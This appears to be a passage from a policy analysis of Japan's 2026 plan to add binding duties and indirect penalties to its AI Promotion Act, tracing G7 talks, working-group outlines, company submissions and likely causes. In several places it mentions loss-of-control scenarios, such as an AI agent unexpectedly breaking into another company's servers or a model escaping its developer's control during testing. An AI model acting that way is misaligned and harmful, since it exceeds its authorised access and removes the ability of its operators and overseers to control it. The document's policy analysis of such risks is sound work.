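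Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, said the Hiroshima process needed to respond quickly to new risks and offered to cooperate on risk evaluation and information sharing. Communist members of the Diet wanted to go much further and had asked the government to urge other countries to suspend or ban the development of the most advanced AI. 春夏冬 pointed out that the G7 was instead discussing how to manage the technology across borders.

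On 9 November France hosted another meeting, on AI security, which Takaichi joined online. According to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), she said that cutting-edge AI was creating new security challenges, such as its use in cyberattacks and loss of control, which crossed borders and required international cooperation. The next day Toshiharu Furukawa, who had become the minister for AI strategy, said she had also told the meeting that Japan was reviewing the AI Promotion Act.

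Takaichi spoke of loss of control, whereas Kishida and Ishiba had warned foreign audiences of disinformation. Their messages compared here are too few to establish that she was the first prime minister to mention loss of control. Seiichiro Murakami had raised it as a minister in 2025, but only with his cabinet colleagues. Takaichi was speaking to other governments while her officials were drafting a law on it.

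"Loss of control" can mean anything from a program entering a computer nobody told it to enter to a superintelligence that people can't switch off. The bill seems to mean something closer to the first. According to a Kyodo News report that IT之家 relayed on 29 November, providers would have to stop their AI from doing things such as unexpectedly breaking into another company's servers. An AI agent could break into a server without being better than people at most tasks.

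In 2025 the government's study group had tied the danger to AGI. By November 2026 officials were proposing a law against loss of control that did not depend on AGI, so they no longer had to decide whether AGI was possible, or when it would come, before they acted.

Son warned in Kyoto about superintelligence in the wrong hands five weeks before Takaichi's statement. Loss of control is a different risk, because it can happen even when a careful company runs the model. The G7 chair's statement is much closer to Takaichi's because it covers both cyber security and loss of control. It also came less than three weeks earlier, from the country that hosted her meeting.

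### From advice to orders

The working group on the law first met on 28 October. The Cabinet Office had set it up because of fears that high-performance AI could put people's lives in serious danger if it is misused or behaves unexpectedly. It has seven members: three professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. George Shishido of the University of Tokyo chairs it. Matsuo, the SoftBank Group director, is in a different group, which is choosing indicators for the Basic Plan.

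The members discussed how well Article 16, which covers government investigations, was working. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), one opinion was that it worked in some places and not in others, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Another was that officials might not be able to use it to demand a report when harm was only likely. Members also noted that industry-specific laws mostly govern how people use AI, so nothing regulates a model while its developer is building or experimenting with it.

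The government also faced a practical problem, because some companies had not cooperated with its investigations under Article 16. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported this admission from the working group's outline of 18 November, which does not identify the companies or the investigations. The admission is strong evidence that the change had a domestic cause, since it shows that asking companies to cooperate had not always worked.

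On 11 November officials gave the group a first draft that divided AI policy into four categories, based on whether a model was above some level of performance and whether a risk was on a specified list. They saw a strong need for binding law only where a high-performance model posed a listed risk. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other three categories. A week later the outline set out what the law should contain.

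| | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Outline of 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Businesses must cooperate with government measures | Providers of high-performance AI must take measures against certain risks |
| Information | Officials can investigate and request cooperation | Providers must report serious harm and answer officials' questions |
| Correction | Guidance and advice | Recommendations and orders |
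| Penalties | None | For breaking the reporting duties or an order |

The outline would also give AISI a larger role, although it does not settle how large.

The group calls the penalties indirect. If a chatbot explained to a user how to make a biological weapon, the provider's failure to prevent this would not be an offence under the new rules. Officials would first demand information, and the provider could be punished for refusing to give it. If they found the safeguards inadequate, they would recommend improvements. If the provider ignored the recommendation, they would issue an order, and they would impose a penalty if it still refused.

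This approach has some advantages for a technology that changes quickly. The Diet does not need to define every unsafe design in advance, and a company that makes an honest mistake gets a chance to correct it. It also lets the government keep its main policy of promoting both AI development and use. The group wrote that it would be inappropriate to regulate these activities as such, and that Japan had no need to change the policy.

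A recommendation followed by an order may be quick enough when a model occasionally gives dangerous answers, but it is too slow when a model is already attacking hospitals. Members had raised emergency orders and direct punishment at their first meeting, but the group settled on indirect penalties. A provider could therefore neglect safety, cause a disaster, cooperate fully afterwards and face no penalty under the new provisions, though other laws might still apply.

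On 27 November the government outlined the bill. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reported that providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, and that officials apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Kyodo also reported that the measures include making models refuse questions about hacking and biological weapons, and that one purpose of the amendment is to address the threat of AI going out of control. The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet, but it still has to decide the detailed criteria for who must comply.

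Ministries also plan to publish an update to voluntary guidance for AI businesses in March 2027, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). The update would cover limiting AI agents' permissions and stopping agents and robots when something goes wrong. These measures deal with control in its everyday sense. For example, an agent that can read a company's accounts but cannot make payments will do less damage if it misbehaves.

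A separate working group is revising the guidance's list of AI risks. It met three times between August and October, and officials withheld their briefing papers each time, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) reported. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell who added a particular risk.

### Which models the law would cover

The proposed law would impose duties on a provider only if its AI was capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and people in Japan used it to some extent. The working group gave no number for either condition.

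Other governments set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's threshold is still 10²⁵ calculations, and California and other American states set theirs at 10²⁶. The EU can fine the provider of a model above its threshold up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, while the American states can impose civil penalties of up to $1 million.

Computation is easy to count but becomes a worse measure of danger as training methods improve. If the computation needed to reach a given ability halves each year, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today with one that takes 10²⁵ in a little over three years. The new model would be just as dangerous but fall far below the American threshold. One opinion at the first meeting was that the law therefore also needed categories based on measured abilities.

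A test of abilities avoids this problem, but somebody has to run it, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. Members also worried that businesses would become timid if they couldn't tell whether the law applied to them. Relying on a test makes AISI's staff and its access to models more important, because officials could hardly defend an order based on a test they couldn't run.

The group proposed exempting services that pose little risk by design, such as those built for one specialised purpose. It also doubted that a company should bear all the duties merely for building another developer's regulated model into its own product. Both limits suit the government's industrial strategy. A Japanese company that adapts a foreign model for shipyards or hospitals would often avoid the new duties, while the foreign developer would have to make the underlying model safe.

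Counting use in Japan makes legal sense because a Japanese law needs some connection with the country, but it is a poor measure of the danger. A criminal abroad could attack a Japanese power company with a model that has no customers in Japan. A model that escapes its developer's control during testing might have no customers anywhere. Members also raised the problem of models whose weights anyone can download and whose developers are unknown, since officials would have nobody to give an order to.

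### What AI companies asked for

On 11 November the working group heard from NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. SB Intuitions is the SoftBank company that develops Japanese language models, so this time SoftBank's group had a formal part in the discussion.

Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarised three of the submissions. Anthropic said voluntary efforts were not enough. It supported clear rules for developers of the most advanced models, including reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept the same evaluations and reports, and reports under the Hiroshima process to count towards the legal duty.

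Google warned against rigid rules and asked the government not to impose duties on companies before they release a model. It wanted any mandatory incident reports limited to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every company, whatever its size or nationality and whether or not it published its model's weights.

SB Intuitions asked officials to request only the information they needed and to protect trade secrets. It also wanted the rules to work equally well on foreign services, because otherwise the burden would fall mainly on companies in Japan.

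These are all ordinary business concerns, and SB Intuitions has an obvious interest in seeing its larger foreign competitors regulated. Its parent company, SoftBank Group, has a less simple interest because it has a stake to protect in OpenAI, one of the providers Jiji expected the bill to cover.

The outline includes protection for trade secrets, consistency with foreign rules and coverage of overseas services. Members had already called for effective enforcement abroad on 28 October, two weeks before they heard from the companies, so lobbying may not explain the coverage of overseas services. The companies may have had more effect on the protection for trade secrets. If SB Intuitions influenced the proposal, it probably did so by making the reporting duties lighter.

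### Becoming the leading AI nation after the United States and China

While some officials were drafting limits on powerful models, others were making AI a goal of national security policy. By the end of 2026, the government plans to revise its three main security documents, the National Security Strategy and the two defence plans that carry it out. Jiji Press' *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reported that the new versions will set the aim of making Japan a leading AI nation after the United States and China. The LDP broadly approved an outline of the economic security sections on 25 November.

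The outline's reason is that diplomacy and defence will depend on economic and technological strength. The government wants to rely less on other countries for AI, invest heavily in self-driving vehicles and physical AI, and gain technology that other countries cannot do without. Much of this is already in the July plan, but including it in the security documents makes it a matter of defence as well as industrial policy.

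Third place would be a big improvement on some measures, since Japan ranked 12th in private AI investment in 2023. Japan may be closer to third on others, because it makes equipment and materials that chip factories worldwide need. Aiming for third also means accepting that two other countries will lead, which is reasonable if strong AI spreads fairly widely and many countries can profit from using it. Someone who expected a superintelligence in 2028 would worry much more about who had the first one and whether third place would still matter afterwards.

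The planned law gives Japan another reason to want alternatives to foreign models. If its ministries and companies could not work without one American provider, officials would hesitate to give that provider an order, since it might leave Japan instead of obeying. Officials could be stricter if several good models were available, but developing Japanese ones will take much longer than passing a bill.

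### An American word in Kyoto

The word "superintelligence" became harder to interpret in September 2026. A US executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change its legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In official federal usage, the term now covers any AI, however simple.

Five days later, Michael Kratsios of the White House launched a declaration in Kyoto called the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. It uses the new term and never the words "artificial intelligence". Constantin reported that 17 countries had endorsed it, including Germany, Italy, Poland, Greece, Bulgaria, Cyprus and the United Kingdom. The launch was in Kyoto, but that does not mean Japan was one of the other ten.

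Japan's endorsement would be weak evidence of its view of superintelligence in any case. The declaration is about using AI for research, and it describes a future in which robotic laboratories run hundreds of experiments at once. A government could support that because it wanted better medicines or good relations with Washington, and Japan had plenty of reasons to want both.

The American term is also hard to translate into Japanese. A translator who used the established Japanese term, *jinkō chōchinō*, would make a text about laboratory robots look like a forecast of machines far beyond human ability. Writing "AI" would give Japanese readers the right meaning but hide the American choice of words. A translator could also keep the English term and explain it in a note.

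Japanese officials did not use the new term in their main AI papers of the following weeks. The communications ministry's translation of the G7 statement uses "frontier AI models", and the working group on the Act kept to "AI" and "high-performance AI". Even so, a search for "superintelligence" in texts from after September 2026 will return passages unrelated to Son's forecasts. At the Kyoto event, Son warned about a future machine, while the declaration used nearly the same word for software that scientists already have.

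### Comparing the possible causes

Concern about Claude Mythos, or models like it, best explains the timing of the June draft. The plan officials wrote in December did not discuss high-performance AI as a security risk. Six months later they were describing AI that finds unknown vulnerabilities, and a news agency with good access to the government named Mythos as the model they had in mind. The ruling party's May white paper had also cited disclosures about Anthropic's models. An official document naming Mythos would be stronger evidence, but the measures are the ones a government would choose if it feared such a model: searching for flaws in its own systems, warning banks and testing what the models can do.

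An AI model that can hack doesn't fully explain the penalties, because Japan could have improved its defences without changing the Act. The companies' refusal to cooperate with investigations is a more important reason. In May, before the draft plan came out, the LDP had already asked the government to consider penalties for companies that ignored requests under Article 16.

Foreign governments supplied examples and probably some of the language. The working group cited Californian and EU law in its case for binding duties, and the phrase "loss of control" was in the G7 statement before Takaichi used it in November. But foreign examples alone do not explain the change, because the experts who designed the 2025 Act knew about the EU's rules and still chose a law without penalties. By 2026, officials considered the danger real and had seen the limits of voluntary cooperation. The foreign laws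 then gave them a model and made it less likely that Japanese rules would drive companies away.

The influence of Japan's security agencies is harder to judge. The Cabinet Secretariat leads the work on cyber defence and the police lead on terrorism, so both had reason to press for information about powerful models. Neither has a member in the working group. But the body responsible for a policy may not be the one that suggested it, and governments rarely publish their security agencies' advice, so these agencies may have had more influence than is visible in the public documents.

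The timing is weak evidence that SoftBank's forecasts influenced the draft plan. Son made his two-year forecast on 1 June and the draft was out by 20 June, but the party had asked for penalties and for evaluations of powerful models before the forecast. In the following months, officials gave cyberattacks, weapons, unexpected behaviour and uncooperative companies as their reasons. They did not cite Son, and the proposal contains neither a date for superintelligence nor a multiple of human intelligence.

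Son and the officials may also have been reacting to the same events, such as the security breaches that Bloomberg connected with his Kyoto warning. Such breaches would be enough to worry both a large investor in OpenAI and a government trying to protect its power stations and banks, even if neither had listened to the other.
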